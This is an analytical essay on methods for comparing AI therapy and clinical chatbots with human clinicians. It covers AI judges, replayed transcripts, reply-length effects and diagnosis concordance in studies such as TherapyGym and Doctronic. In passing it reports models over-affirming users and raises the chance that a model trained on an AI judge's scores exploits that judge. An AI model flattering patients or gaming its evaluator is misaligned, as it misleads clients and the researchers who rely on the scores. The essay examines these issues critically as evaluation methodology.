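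The chatbot scored higher than the human therapists on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but lower on skills specific to CBT. It had trouble finding the beliefs behind a student's problem, helping the student reach their own conclusions, and fitting the technique to the person. Rizzi and colleagues also found their models strong on understanding and warmth, but their AI judges were just as generous in scoring CBT skills. Five of the seven set-ups averaged between 5.2 and 5.8 out of 6 on guided discovery, compared with a human average of 2.73.

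The judges may explain part of that disagreement, since human raters were stricter on the items that are hardest to judge. The simulated patients may explain another part. Each had a profile listing their typical automatic thoughts, which a CBT therapist is supposed to find, and a language model with such a profile will probably bring them up when asked. A real student worried about a presentation may not know the underlying belief, or may not want to say it.

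### Sessions already labelled good or bad

Comparing a model with both good and bad human sessions avoids having to choose which average to use. Two 2024 studies did this for motivational interviewing. They are useful mainly for their designs, because the models they tested are now several generations old.

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measures 13 therapist behaviours, including six kinds of reflection, three kinds of open question, problem-solving and reassurance. A GPT-based classifier labelled every therapist turn in 155 high-quality and 104 low-quality human therapy transcripts, and in sessions where GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models talked to simulated clients. The researchers compared how often each behaviour occurred, how early it came, and whether it suited what the client had just said.

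The good human therapists reflected clients' emotions 8.3 percentage points more often than the poor ones and offered solutions 9.2 points less often. GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 points more often than the average human therapist and asked fewer questions about the client's experiences. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often behaved like therapists in low-quality sessions.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the results. By frequency, GPT-4 fell on the low-quality side for 6 of the 13 behaviours and on the high-quality side for 4. Averaged over frequency, timing and response to the client, 34% of its results were on the high-quality side, 32% were on the low-quality side and 34% were too close to call. GPT-4 also offered solutions 27.3 points more often than even the low-quality therapists did, about three times the gap between the low- and high-quality therapists. The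 models went well beyond the high-quality therapists in reflecting clients' strengths, so GPT-4 lies outside the human range in both directions and doesn't really resemble either group.

Reply length probably contributed to this. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, the models' replies were about two to three times as long as those of good human therapists. A long reply can reflect a feeling, reassure the client and suggest three solutions, and the classifier in Chiu and colleagues' study could credit one turn with several behaviours. A model that says more will therefore show more of most behaviours, desirable or not.

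The classifier was also weak. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it catches with the share of its labels that are correct, was 58%, compared with 14% for random labels. This was respectable for a difficult task with 13 categories, but the classifier still made many errors, which could affect human speech and AI text differently. Chiu and colleagues say they measured which behaviours occurred and when, not how skilfully the therapist performed them.

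The second 2024 study assessed therapy from the client's point of view. Its method, ClientCAST, uses language models to play clients based on those in counselling videos. After talking to an AI therapist, the simulated client fills in standard questionnaires about the outcome of the session, the relationship with the therapist and the client's feelings. As a human reference, the simulated clients also filled in the same questionnaires about the original sessions between two people.

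The questionnaires clearly separated high-quality from low-quality human sessions on outcome and relationship, but not on positivity or arousal, two of the four feelings measured. The AI therapists scored close to the high-quality human sessions on relationship and slightly below them on outcome. On feelings, they scored between the high-quality and low-quality sessions, but this means little for positivity, because the high-quality sessions did not reliably score higher on it than the low-quality ones. The reason is that a session in which a client faces something painful may be both useful and unpleasant.

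Another difference is that the simulated client had taken part in the sessions with AI therapists that it rated, but it rated the sessions with human therapists from transcripts in which a real person was the client.

The models' tendency to rush into solutions depended partly on their instructions. When Chiu and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4 to focus less on solutions, it offered them in 26.5% of its replies instead of 47.6%. The Llama models also offered fewer solutions, but the same kind of instruction failed to make them ask more questions. Since these studies, researchers have moved from counting behaviours towards using AI judges to score whole sessions for skill, which is closer to what a human supervisor does. Complaints about how models validate clients have persisted. The 2024 models leaned on phrases like "It is understandable", while good human therapists more often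 helped clients explore a bad feeling. Two years later, Herbener told Dolan that assessments of chatbots may need new measures for their tendency to affirm users too much, because challenging a client's beliefs is often an important part of therapy.

### Human and AI scores in TherapyGym

Huang and colleagues used an AI judge of this newer kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the CTRS rubric, to score both the human sessions in AnnoMI and AI sessions. The high-quality human sessions averaged 0.41 out of 1 and the low-quality ones 0.13. In a separate experiment, the judge scored eight language models that each held short conversations with 10 simulated patients. Their averages ranged from 0.29 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 averaged 0.76.

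Huang and colleagues do not compare these two sets of scores, but readers will, because the same judge scored both on the same scale. Seven of the eight models scored above the good human counsellors, including Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, at 0.45. Taken literally, these scores would mean that almost any chatbot is a better therapist than a good human, and that DeepSeek-R1 is twice as good.

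*Data Augmentation for Reliability and Fairness in Counselling Quality* explains that AnnoMI's quality labels record how well the therapist followed general principles of client-centred counselling. The CTRS is a scale for CBT, so the human counsellors were scored on a therapy they weren't practising, whereas the AI therapists had instructions to act as professional CBT therapists.

The effect appears in the scores for individual items. The next table shows the judge's scores for the 110 good AnnoMI sessions, converted to the usual scale from 0 to 6, beside the expert ratings of the Goldberg sample, whose clinicians were learning or practising CBT.

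| CTRS item | Community clinicians, CBT, expert raters | Good motivational interviewing, AI judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.53 | 0.94 | −1.59 |
| Feedback | 2.39 | 2.26 | −0.13 |
| Understanding | 3.24 | 3.72 | +0.48 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 3.96 | 4.15 | +0.19 |
| Collaboration | 3.27 | 3.18 | −0.09 |
| Pacing | 2.92 | 2.84 | −0.08 |
| Guided discovery | 2.73 | 2.58 | −0.15 |
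| Key cognitions or behaviours | 2.84 | 2.71 | −0.13 |
| Strategy for change | 2.69 | 2.05 | −0.64 |
| CBT technique | 2.33 | 1.73 | −0.60 |
| Homework | 2.14 | 0.83 | −1.31 |

The good AnnoMI sessions total 27 points and the community clinicians' sessions 31. The whole gap comes from four items that a motivational interviewer has least reason to satisfy: agenda, homework, strategy for change and CBT technique. The two groups score almost the same on the other seven. Without the four items, the good AnnoMI sessions would average 0.51 out of 1 instead of 0.41. The AI models also did worst on agenda and homework, so their scores would rise too, and dropping the items would narrow the gap between them and the AnnoMI sessions without necessarily closing it.

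Huang and colleagues exaggerate when they call these demonstration videos real clinician-led sessions. However, *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* reports a survey of the experts who annotated the dataset, and their answers suggest that the dialogues reflect good and bad motivational interviewing as it happens in practice.

The AI scores also have problems. Each AI therapist had only five turns per conversation, while the CTRS is meant for full sessions. Scores for the same model vary between experiments. Untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.29 in the experiment with eight models, but 0.16, 0.19 and 0.23 in other experiments in the same paper, which used different simulated patients, different numbers of sessions and slightly different sets of items. That 0.13 range equals almost nine points on the full CTRS. With 10 patients per model,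 small differences between models mean little. Gemini ranks first in the paper's text, but DeepSeek-R1 has the higher listed average.

### Whether one judge can score both

Suppose for the moment that all the human sessions were CBT and of the right length. The comparison would still depend on the AI judge, which is a measuring instrument and can have a bias like any other. Write the judge's score for a session as its true quality plus a bias that depends on the kind of session:

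score = quality + bias

When the judge compares two human sessions, the same bias affects both scores and cancels out, so the judge can separate good human sessions from bad ones even if it scores them all too low. When it compares an AI session with a human one, the difference in scores is the difference in quality plus the difference between the two biases. If a model scores 0.65 and the humans 0.41, but the judge scores AI text 0.15 too high relative to human text, the real gap is 0.09, not 0.24. The AnnoMI test does not measure that 0.15, however well the judge does on it.

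To measure the bias, researchers need trusted scores for both AI and human sessions, and Huang and colleagues have them for the AI sessions. The two CBT practitioners, who did not know which model had produced each conversation, scored 20 sessions with the untrained Qwen3-4B and 20 with a version trained by reinforcement learning with the judge's scores as the reward. The practitioners' scores averaged 0.15 for the untrained model and 0.57 for the trained one, and the judge's averaged 0.16 and 0.59. On a smaller set, a clinician from outside the project also scored the trained model higher, at 0.69 against 0.19. The judge does not seem to inflate its overall scores for AI text, at least compared with clinicians who read the same text.

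The judge and the practitioners agree closely on the average score but differ on individual items. For the untrained model, the judge gave 0.43 for understanding and 0.58 for interpersonal effectiveness, while the practitioners gave 0.26 and 0.38. For the trained model, the judge still scored both items about 0.1 higher than the practitioners did. It scored homework lower than they did. The judge therefore overrates AI sessions on relationship skills, where chatbots seem to have their biggest advantage over human therapists.

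The human sessions have no such check. Nobody on the project scored the 133 AnnoMI transcripts on the CTRS, and a label of "high" or "low" can't show whether 0.41 is too harsh, too generous or right. The scores resemble those of the Goldberg sample on seven of the eleven items, which is mildly reassuring, but the sessions are different. Good demonstrations ought to score higher than the work of average clinicians who are still in training, so an accurate judge might be expected to give them a larger lead than this one did.

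Other tests partly support the AI judge. A judge of this kind might reward jargon or long replies, which chatbots produce easily, so Huang and colleagues took 320 sessions and rewrote two or three of the therapist's turns in each. One version added CBT terms without improving the content, which raised the average number of such terms from 1.87 to 6.38. Another made the turns longer and smoother. The original sessions scored 0.232 on average, the ones with added jargon 0.228 and the longer ones 0.227. This is good evidence that neither change raises the total score on its own, which weakens one explanation for the models' high scores. Length can still matter in other comparisons, such as those that score single replies in a fixed dialogue, and the researchers note that a model could exploit the judge in subtler ways.

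The judge also ranks sessions in roughly the order that clinicians do. Its rank correlation with the practitioners, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.51 with the prompt that Huang and colleagues used on the human sessions, and 0.56 when they added examples of each skill. The two practitioners' correlation with each other averaged 0.58, and a judge can't be expected to agree with clinicians much better than they agree among themselves. Other models make worse judges. On the understanding item, o3-mini's correlations with the practitioners were 0.13 and −0.13 under its two prompts.

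The 30 conversations that three AI judges scored so differently were with the untrained model. The same judges also scored 30 conversations with the trained model.

| Judge | Untrained model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

All three judges score the trained model well above the untrained one, and two of them had no part in its training, so the ranking is solid. The absolute scores vary too much between judges to be reliable, and the disagreement on single items is extreme. For example, Claude gave the untrained model 0.19 for pacing, while o3-mini gave it 0.88.

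With Claude as the judge, the good human counsellors average 0.41 and the untrained model scores far lower. But the model would score higher than the counsellors if its score came from o3-mini and theirs from Claude. The two judges' scores for the model differ by 0.25, which is nearly as large as the gap between the good and bad human sessions.

Safety scores need the same caution. The judge in TherapyGym also flags four kinds of dangerous lapse, such as ignoring signs of suicide risk. It caught 61 of the 71 lapses the practitioners identified, but it also raised 68 flags where they saw no problem, which was more than half of its total. This is a sensible balance for a screening tool, because a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. But a comparison of lapse rates between human and AI sessions would mostly be reliable only if false alarms were equally common in both. The judge flagged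 48% of the low-quality AnnoMI sessions for giving medical advice, against 7% of the high-quality ones. This fits bad motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor tells the client what to do.

### Spoken and typed sessions

The most obvious difference between the human and AI sessions is that the humans spoke and most of the AIs wrote. A chatbot's turn is a paragraph that usually names the patient's feeling, praises them for sharing it and asks a question. Because transcripts omit tone and gesture, a judge may find more evidence of understanding in that paragraph than in the record of a human session, even if the clinician's nod helped the patient more.

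One experiment in TherapyGym hints at such an effect. Huang and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate real CBT therapists, using their turns in a commercial collection of counselling transcripts. The model's average score over all eleven items fell from 0.20 to 0.14, although imitation should have raised it if the judge gave high scores to what human therapists say. Understanding dropped from 0.50 to 0.30 and interpersonal effectiveness from 0.61 to 0.32, the two skills on which the human counsellors in AnnoMI did best.

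The judge may undervalue the short, plain turns that work well in person. But the training may also have made a small model worse, for example by teaching it therapist-like phrases that did not fit what the simulated patient had just said. Fine-tuning on transcripts often has this effect, and the paper does not distinguish between the two explanations. I think the result is a reason to suspect that the judge is biased against human speech, but it does not measure that bias.

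A direct test would take little work. Researchers could have a model rewrite the therapist's turns in human transcripts as clean prose, without changing their content, and measure how much the judge's scores rise. They could also rewrite AI sessions in the broken style of speech and measure how much the scores fall. The jargon and length tests in TherapyGym already change one surface feature at a time in this way.

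The problem remains with human raters if they too read transcripts, as the graduate students in Herbener and colleagues' study did. Blinding them is also difficult, since a rater can usually tell transcribed speech from a chatbot's messages.

It helps if the same people assess both the AI and the human sessions. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), psychologists compared whole CBT sessions by human peer counsellors with sessions by a language model that a team of peer counsellors had prompted. The researchers chose whole sessions because earlier work had found models better than human counsellors at writing a single empathetic reply, which is weak evidence of how they handle a full session. When the same people score both, a gap between human and AI scores can't come from research groups applying a scale differently, though it can still come from assessors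 preferring one style of talking.

The comparison is cleanest when the human clinicians also type, as the doctors in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark did, because no tone of voice is lost in transcription. Text-based counselling services could supply similar material for therapy if their clients agreed to share it.

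## Giving the model a recorded patient's words

The doctors and models in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark answered the same patients. Most comparisons in psychotherapy lack this advantage, but researchers can gain it through replay, in which they insert the model into a past session.

### How replay works

Researchers start with the transcript of a real session and keep everything the patient said. At each point where the clinician spoke, they show the model the conversation so far and ask it for the next reply. Raters or an AI judge then score the clinician's replies and the model's, ideally without knowing who wrote which.

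Researchers also have to decide which clinician turns the model sees. Usually it sees the clinician's recorded words, not its own earlier replies, so the conversation stays coherent. The alternative is to keep the model's replies and follow them with the patient's recorded words. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of voice assistants, avoids this because even a small departure from the original conversation can make the recorded follow-ups meaningless.

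Replay's great strength is that the human and the model face the same patient at the same moment. A patient who is hard to talk to makes the task harder for both, which makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, replay needs half as many sessions to reach the same precision as a comparison in which the human and the model see separate patients. The patients are also real. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) chose replay for *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* because, they note, language models playing clients tend to be unrealistically agreeable.

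### A better question with no answer

An invented session shows the main weakness of the design. In a six-turn recording, a 52-year-old woman tells a clinician that she has been drinking more since the spring. The clinician asks how much she drinks in an evening, and she answers, "Three glasses, sometimes four." The clinician asks whether she has tried to cut down, and she says she did for nine days in June. The clinician suggests that she keep a diary of her drinks.

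At the second turn the model asks, "What happened in the spring?" This is a better question than the clinician's, because she brought up the spring herself and it may be the reason she drinks. If her sister died in April, she might have talked about it for ten minutes, and the rest of the session would have been about grief. But her recorded reply was to the clinician's question, so the model still gets "Three glasses, sometimes four."

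If the researchers show the model the clinician's real words, its question disappears, and at the fourth turn it may ask about the spring again. If they keep the model's own words, the woman seems to dodge the question, and the model could reasonably conclude that she doesn't want to discuss it. Either way, her recorded words are the same whatever the model writes:

| Model's reply at the second turn | What it might have led to | What the recording supplies |
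|---|---|---|
| "What happened in the spring?" | She talks about her sister | "Three glasses, sometimes four" |
| "You're wrecking your liver." | She says little more, or leaves | "Three glasses, sometimes four" |
| Eighty words of sympathy and no question | She says thank you and waits | "Three glasses, sometimes four" |

A rater can still see that the first reply is better than the second, but the scores don't reflect what the woman would have revealed after the first or that she would have disengaged after the second. Replay therefore measures single replies, even when researchers add up the scores for a whole session.

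Jha and colleagues' paper gives a real example in which a man describes his father drinking undiluted alcohol in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" and the man replied, "No, nothing." At that point Gemini 2.5 Pro instead wrote that the father's behaviour had drawn a clear line for the son about drinking, which "No, nothing" doesn't answer. Gemini used the image of a line again in its next reply. It could not see its previous reply, so replay can also make a model look more repetitive than it would be in a live conversation.

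What a therapist says does seem to affect how the client responds. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used language models to score about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. Therapists' empathy and exploration were weakly but consistently correlated, turn by turn, with how much clients disclosed and how much emotion they expressed. A client who is opening up may also draw more empathy from the therapist. But if the therapist's words cause even part of the correlation, replay leaves that effect out. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which uses replay to study how a model's earlier messages affect its later ones, explicitly excludes any effect that comes through the user adapting.

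The model also continues work that the clinician began. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) sorted therapists' turns into ten kinds of move, such as asking, reflecting, challenging and teaching a skill. They tested three models first in replay, on transcripts of human therapy, and then in sessions that the models led from the start with a simulated patient. In replay the models taught skills about as often as human clinicians did. In their own sessions they almost never did, because they continued exercises that a clinician had begun but rarely began one themselves. When GPT-5.6 Terra led the session, it asked questions nearly half as often as in replay and reflected the client's words three times as often. The simulated patients may account for some of this change. Still, a researcher who ran only the replay would have concluded that the models teach skills at a normal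 human rate.

The quality of the inherited conversation can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, tested models on conversations with the same user messages but either good or poor versions of the chatbot's earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good replies and below it after the poor ones. Models might likewise rank differently when tested on an expert's therapy sessions than on a trainee's.

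### Replay in motivational interviewing

Jha and colleagues, who work at a psychiatric hospital in Bangalore, India, first tested ten models on 96 short transcripts they had put together from training videos and memories of clients. A psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's side of these as well as she could, with no time limit. They then tested the best three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3 27B, on 34 recorded sessions in which an addiction psychiatrist had treated 30 patients. Two coders scored all the versions on the MITI. The table gives the results for the recorded sessions.

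| Measure | Threshold for good practice | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reflections that are complex | 50% | 39% | 96–99% |
| Reflections per question | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per reply | None | 7 | 27–46 |

Jha and colleagues also ranked the four therapists on each session by five measures, one of which rewarded short replies. Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. On the handcrafted transcripts, where the psychiatrist had unlimited time, the best models only roughly matched her. Much of the models' lead in the real sessions may therefore reflect the pressure she was under in live conversation. The result is fair for ordinary care, but it comes from one clinician's sessions, so it doesn't show how much clinicians vary.

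Some of the lead also comes from the scoring. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be a more helpful response than a complex reflection, but the MITI has no code for "yeah" and counts the reflection towards competence. They describe the models' share of complex reflections as unnaturally high. Their prompt explained reflections, affirmations and other skills that the MITI measures, whereas the psychiatrist was treating a patient. The MITI also rewards clinicians for encouraging patients to talk in favour of change, but every such statement in the models' transcripts was a patient's response to the psychiatrist.

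Live conversations have given much lower scores. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o talked for 45 minutes with actors playing patients. It averaged 2.5 out of 5 for technique and 2.7 for relationship, below the MITI's thresholds for fair practice, while the models in Jha and colleagues' own study scored above 4. They suggest the other study's simpler prompt may explain the gap. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to replay.

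Two other psychiatrists could hardly tell the models from the human psychiatrist. They read 288 transcripts, knowing that two thirds had an AI therapist, and guessed correctly 56% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have been right 67% of the time. They labelled 51% of the human transcripts as AI, 57% of Gemini's and 60% of Gemma's. But these were the handcrafted transcripts, in which a human had polished every line. The difference would probably have been obvious in the real sessions, where the psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long.

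Other replay studies measure how closely the model's reply resembles the therapist's. In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Teferra, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a reply for each of 3,706 therapist turns in 154 public sessions. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. An AI-based score for how well the reply fitted the context averaged 0.72 out of 1. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.01).

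Both figures are hard to interpret. Teferra and colleagues did not score random or out-of-context replies for comparison, so a reader can't tell how much better 0.72 is than the score of an irrelevant reply. The similarity score also treats the therapist's reply as the right answer. In the invented session, "What happened in the spring?" would probably score low because it doesn't resemble a question about glasses. Both scores fell over a session, and the researchers suggest this may show that models struggle with long conversations, but the decline was only 0.0005 per step, or about 0.01 over an average session of 24 therapist turns. Venkat Bhat, the senior author, told the University of Toronto that "sounds supportive" is not the same as "safe and effective therapy".

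Human therapists scored higher than GPT-4 in an older study, *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, a different group from the one that built TherapyGym, trained a classifier to label therapists' work as high or low quality. It rated 52.69% of the human therapists' items as high quality and 38.45% of GPT-4's. A prompt written to fix GPT-4's weaknesses, such as too few simple reflections, raised its share to 46.84%.

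The human figure is doubtful, however. The source was AnnoMI, where 83% of the sessions are labelled high quality. Because so few were low quality, Huang, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write more dialogues, raising the total from 133 to 598. These additions probably lowered the human share from 83% to 53%, and GPT-4 may have been compared partly with its own writing. The classifier also marked replies down for commas and apostrophes, although the transcriber decides where the commas go in a transcript of speech.

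### The chosen moments in Mind Companion

In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built an animated AI therapist and tested its replies against 45 real sessions. The therapists used acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT that teaches people to make room for difficult feelings and act on their values. The researchers kept 320 moments from the sessions' 30,565 turns. GPT-5.2 picked out the points where clients showed strong emotion, and the researchers then discarded those where the therapist's reply had fewer than 30 characters, a cutoff that excludes short empathic replies such as "That sounds really painful."

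Three models wrote replies for the same moments, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 7. The therapists' replies averaged 30 words and scored 4.67 overall. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 33 words and scored 6.23, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 66 and scored 6.47, and GPT-5.2 averaged 84 and scored 6.53. Eleven mental health professionals then compared GPT-5.2's replies with the therapists' for ten of the moments, without knowing which was which. They scored GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 and the therapists' 3.52. They also rated 90% of the model's replies as consistent with ACT, against 38% of the therapists', although seven of the eleven had little or no knowledge of ACT.

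The selection favours the therapists in some ways and the models in others. Discarding the shortest replies, such as "mm" and "yes", raises the human average because a judge would have scored them badly. It also removes the moments when a skilled therapist chose to say almost nothing, when a model that always writes a paragraph would look worst. Choosing emotional moments probably helps the models, because raters often score chatbots highly for warmth. The test also leaves out most of the ordinary work of a session, such as explaining an exercise or agreeing on a plan. The human score of 4.67 therefore describes isolated replies at 1% of the turns and can't serve as a baseline for whole ACT sessions.

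The sessions came from a study that reported high effectiveness, yet the professionals scored these therapists below the middle of the scale. Kamber and colleagues think the evaluation method is the likely reason. Therapists rely on brief remarks and gestures that seem insubstantial in writing, and the models had the therapists' earlier replies to build on.

### Reply length, tone and silence

In all of these studies with available lengths, the models wrote more than the humans, and longer replies tend to score higher. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* gives an example from another field. Gemini's answers were about twice as long as those of two other models, and it scored highest. Length alone explained about 56% of the variation in total scores, and Gemini's lead disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

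| Study | Human reply | Model reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 7 words (median) | 27–46 words | Models |
| Kamber and colleagues | 30 words (average) | 33–84 words | Models |
| Lamm and colleagues | 1,587 characters (median) | 1,674 characters | About equal |

The last row comes from *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote replies to invented patient messages in an online CBT programme, where therapists normally write to their patients. Clinicians who did not know the source of each reply rated overall quality at 3.96 out of 5 for the psychologists and 4.00 for the model. They still rated the model higher for empathy, at 4.31 against 4.08. This suggests that much of the usual advantage of language models disappears when humans also write at length, but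 the evidence is indirect because Llama 3.1 70B was weaker than the models in *Mind Companion*.

Length can't explain the whole gap in scores, since GPT-4.1 mini scored far higher than the therapists while writing about as much on average. But the therapists' replies averaged 30 words with a standard deviation of 48, so a few very long ones must have pulled the average up. The typical therapist reply was probably much shorter than the typical reply from GPT-4.1 mini.

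The psychiatrist in Jha and colleagues' study spoke about 64 times per session. At seven words a time, that comes to roughly 450 words, while the patient said about 1,200. At 46 words a time, Grok would have said about 2,900 words, more than twice as many as the patient, in a therapy that tries to get the patient talking. A real patient would have had less time to speak or would have interrupted, but the recorded patient's words stay the same.

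Transcripts also break a patient's story wherever the clinician murmured "okay", and replay prompts the model for a full reply at each of those points. If the clinician waited silently for ten seconds and the patient then went on, the transcript has no clinician turn, so the model never has to decide whether to wait. Transcripts omit the clinician's tone too, which may have made a seven-word question sound kind.

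Researchers can reduce the effect of length by telling the models to be brief. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support, had its judge mark down therapists whose turns often ran past four sentences. When the models were told to stay within four sentences, their scores returned to near the usual level. Replay studies could set a limit based on the clinician's own average, although a model limited to seven words would still lack the clinician's voice and face.

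### Transcripts in training data

A model may already have been trained on the session it is replaying. Teferra and colleagues used transcripts from YouTube and other public websites, which an earlier research team had published as a collection in 2019, five years before the release of the GPT-4o mini version that Teferra and colleagues tested. The same risk applies to AnnoMI, the source of the human comparison sessions in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

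A model that has memorized a session could reproduce the therapist's next line, which would raise its similarity score. It could also use what the patient reveals later, so a question that looks perceptive might come from knowing the answer. GPT-4o mini's average similarity of 0.29 suggests that it was not reciting many of the therapists' lines, but doesn't show whether it used what patients revealed later. Researchers could test for memorization by giving a model half of a therapist's line and asking it to complete the line, or by comparing its results on public and private sessions. Models are less likely to have memorized the sessions that Jha and colleagues and Kamber and colleagues used, because those came from clinical recordings that had not been on public websites.

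### Questions that replay can answer

Many useful questions concern a single reply. A hospital might want to know whether a model detects a hint of suicidal thoughts in a patient's words, or whether it gives advice before the patient has finished explaining the problem. A developer might want to check that a new version of a model handles the same 500 difficult moments at least as well as the old one. Replay suits these questions because every model gets the same text and a bad answer puts no patient at risk. For the same reason, *Audio MultiChallenge* scores only a model's response to the final turn of a fixed conversation.

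Replay also fits the use Lamm and colleagues have in mind, in which a model drafts a message and a therapist edits it before the patient sees it. Because the therapist still judges where the conversation should go, the quality of the draft is worth measuring by itself. For an AI that leads whole sessions, Jha and colleagues recommend rigorous tests in simulated conversations, followed by trials with real patients.

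## Comparing the AI with what the treating clinician decided

Replay tests a model's next reply, but patients usually see a doctor to get a decision, such as a diagnosis and a plan for treatment or tests. Clinicians write both down after a visit, so researchers can give an AI the same case and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. The share of cases in which the two match is called concordance. It takes little work to measure because the visits and notes already exist. Developers often report concordance, and journalists often read it as accuracy, but an AI can have high concordance and low accuracy, or the reverse.

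### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a sore throat is a strep infection, and the clinician answers it correctly for 80% of patients. An AI that is always right agrees with the clinician on those 80%. An AI that is right for 90% of patients, with errors unrelated to the clinician's, agrees on 74%, because both are right for 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong for 2% (0.1 × 0.2). An AI that copies the clinician agrees on 100%, although it is right for only 80%.

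| AI | How often it is right | How often it agrees with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Better than the clinician, independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| As good as the clinician, independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Copies the clinician | 80% | 100% |

The last two AIs are equally accurate, but their concordance differs by 32 points. In general, if the clinician is right in a share c of cases, the AI is right in a share a, and their errors are independent, concordance is ca + (1 − c)(1 − a).

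Concordance limits how far the AI's accuracy can be from the clinician's, because the two can only differ in accuracy on cases where they disagree. If they agree on 81% of cases, their accuracy differs by at most 19 percentage points. If the clinician is right 80% of the time, the AI could be right anywhere from 61% to 99% of the time.

Real visits have many possible diagnoses, so a doctor and an AI seldom give the same wrong answer if their errors are independent. Often they are not. A patient who describes a heart attack as heartburn may mislead both the doctor and the AI, and the shared mistake then counts as a match.

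Clinicians don't always agree with each other either. The American Medical Association's *Telehealth, in-person diagnoses match up nearly 90% of the time* describes a large Mayo Clinic study that compared video diagnoses with in-person ones. An AI that agrees with the clinician 90% of the time may therefore do so about as often as a second clinician would.

### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care visits

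*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) tested Doctronic, a system of more than 100 cooperating language-model agents that interviews a patient by text chat and writes a clinical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. The study covered 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025. Each patient chatted with Doctronic and then saw a clinician by video. GPT-4 compared Doctronic's note with the clinician's.

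Doctronic's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and at least one of its top four matched in 95.4%. GPT-4 judged the two plans compatible in 99.2%. These figures depend on how loosely the judge defines a match. Its instructions gave "lower back pain" and "sciatica" as an example of consistent diagnoses. It also rated how similarly a clinician would interpret the case from each note, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

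A physician then reviewed the 97 pairs of notes in which GPT-4 had found no match between the main diagnoses:

| Physician's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Doctronic's note better | 35 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
| Impossible to decide | 17 |

Counting the 36 as matches raises agreement on the main diagnosis to about 88%. According to the abstract, the AI was better in 36.1% of the discordant cases and the human in 9.3%. Those are 7% and 2% of all visits.

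The reviewing physician knew which notes were Doctronic's. Hayat and colleagues write that blinding "proved impractical" because the AI's notes were so uniform that a reader recognised them after a few pairs. The clinicians' notes were also much shorter, and in the published examples their history section often contains only "See intake", a reference to information the AI had collected. A reviewer who judges reasoning from notes will tend to favour the clinician or AI that recorded more of its reasoning.

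Some of the AI's wins still look deserved. For example, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection and recommended urine tests and a scan. The clinician recorded "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms.

Nobody reviewed the matching diagnoses in the same way or found out what happened to the patients. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", but elsewhere in the paper they credit Doctronic with an accurate diagnosis and a safe plan in virtually all cases.

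### When the clinician has read the AI's answer

The clinicians in the Doctronic study received the AI's note before each visit. In one published example, a 66-year-old woman had thrush, a fungal infection of the mouth. The clinician's prescription repeats the drug, strength and dose in the AI's note almost word for word, and differs only in setting treatment at 14 days instead of 7 to 14. The prescription may have been good care, but the match is weak evidence that the AI was right, because the clinician may have just accepted its advice.

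Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a clinician working alone is right for 80 of 100 patients and an AI is right for 70, with independent errors. They would disagree on 38 patients. If the clinician instead saw the AI's answer first and adopted it for half of those 38, they would disagree on only 19.

| Out of 100 patients | Clinician decides alone | Clinician sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
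| AI right | 70 | 70 |
| Clinician right | 80 | 75 |
| Both agree | 62 | 81 |
| Both agree and are wrong | 6 | 18 |

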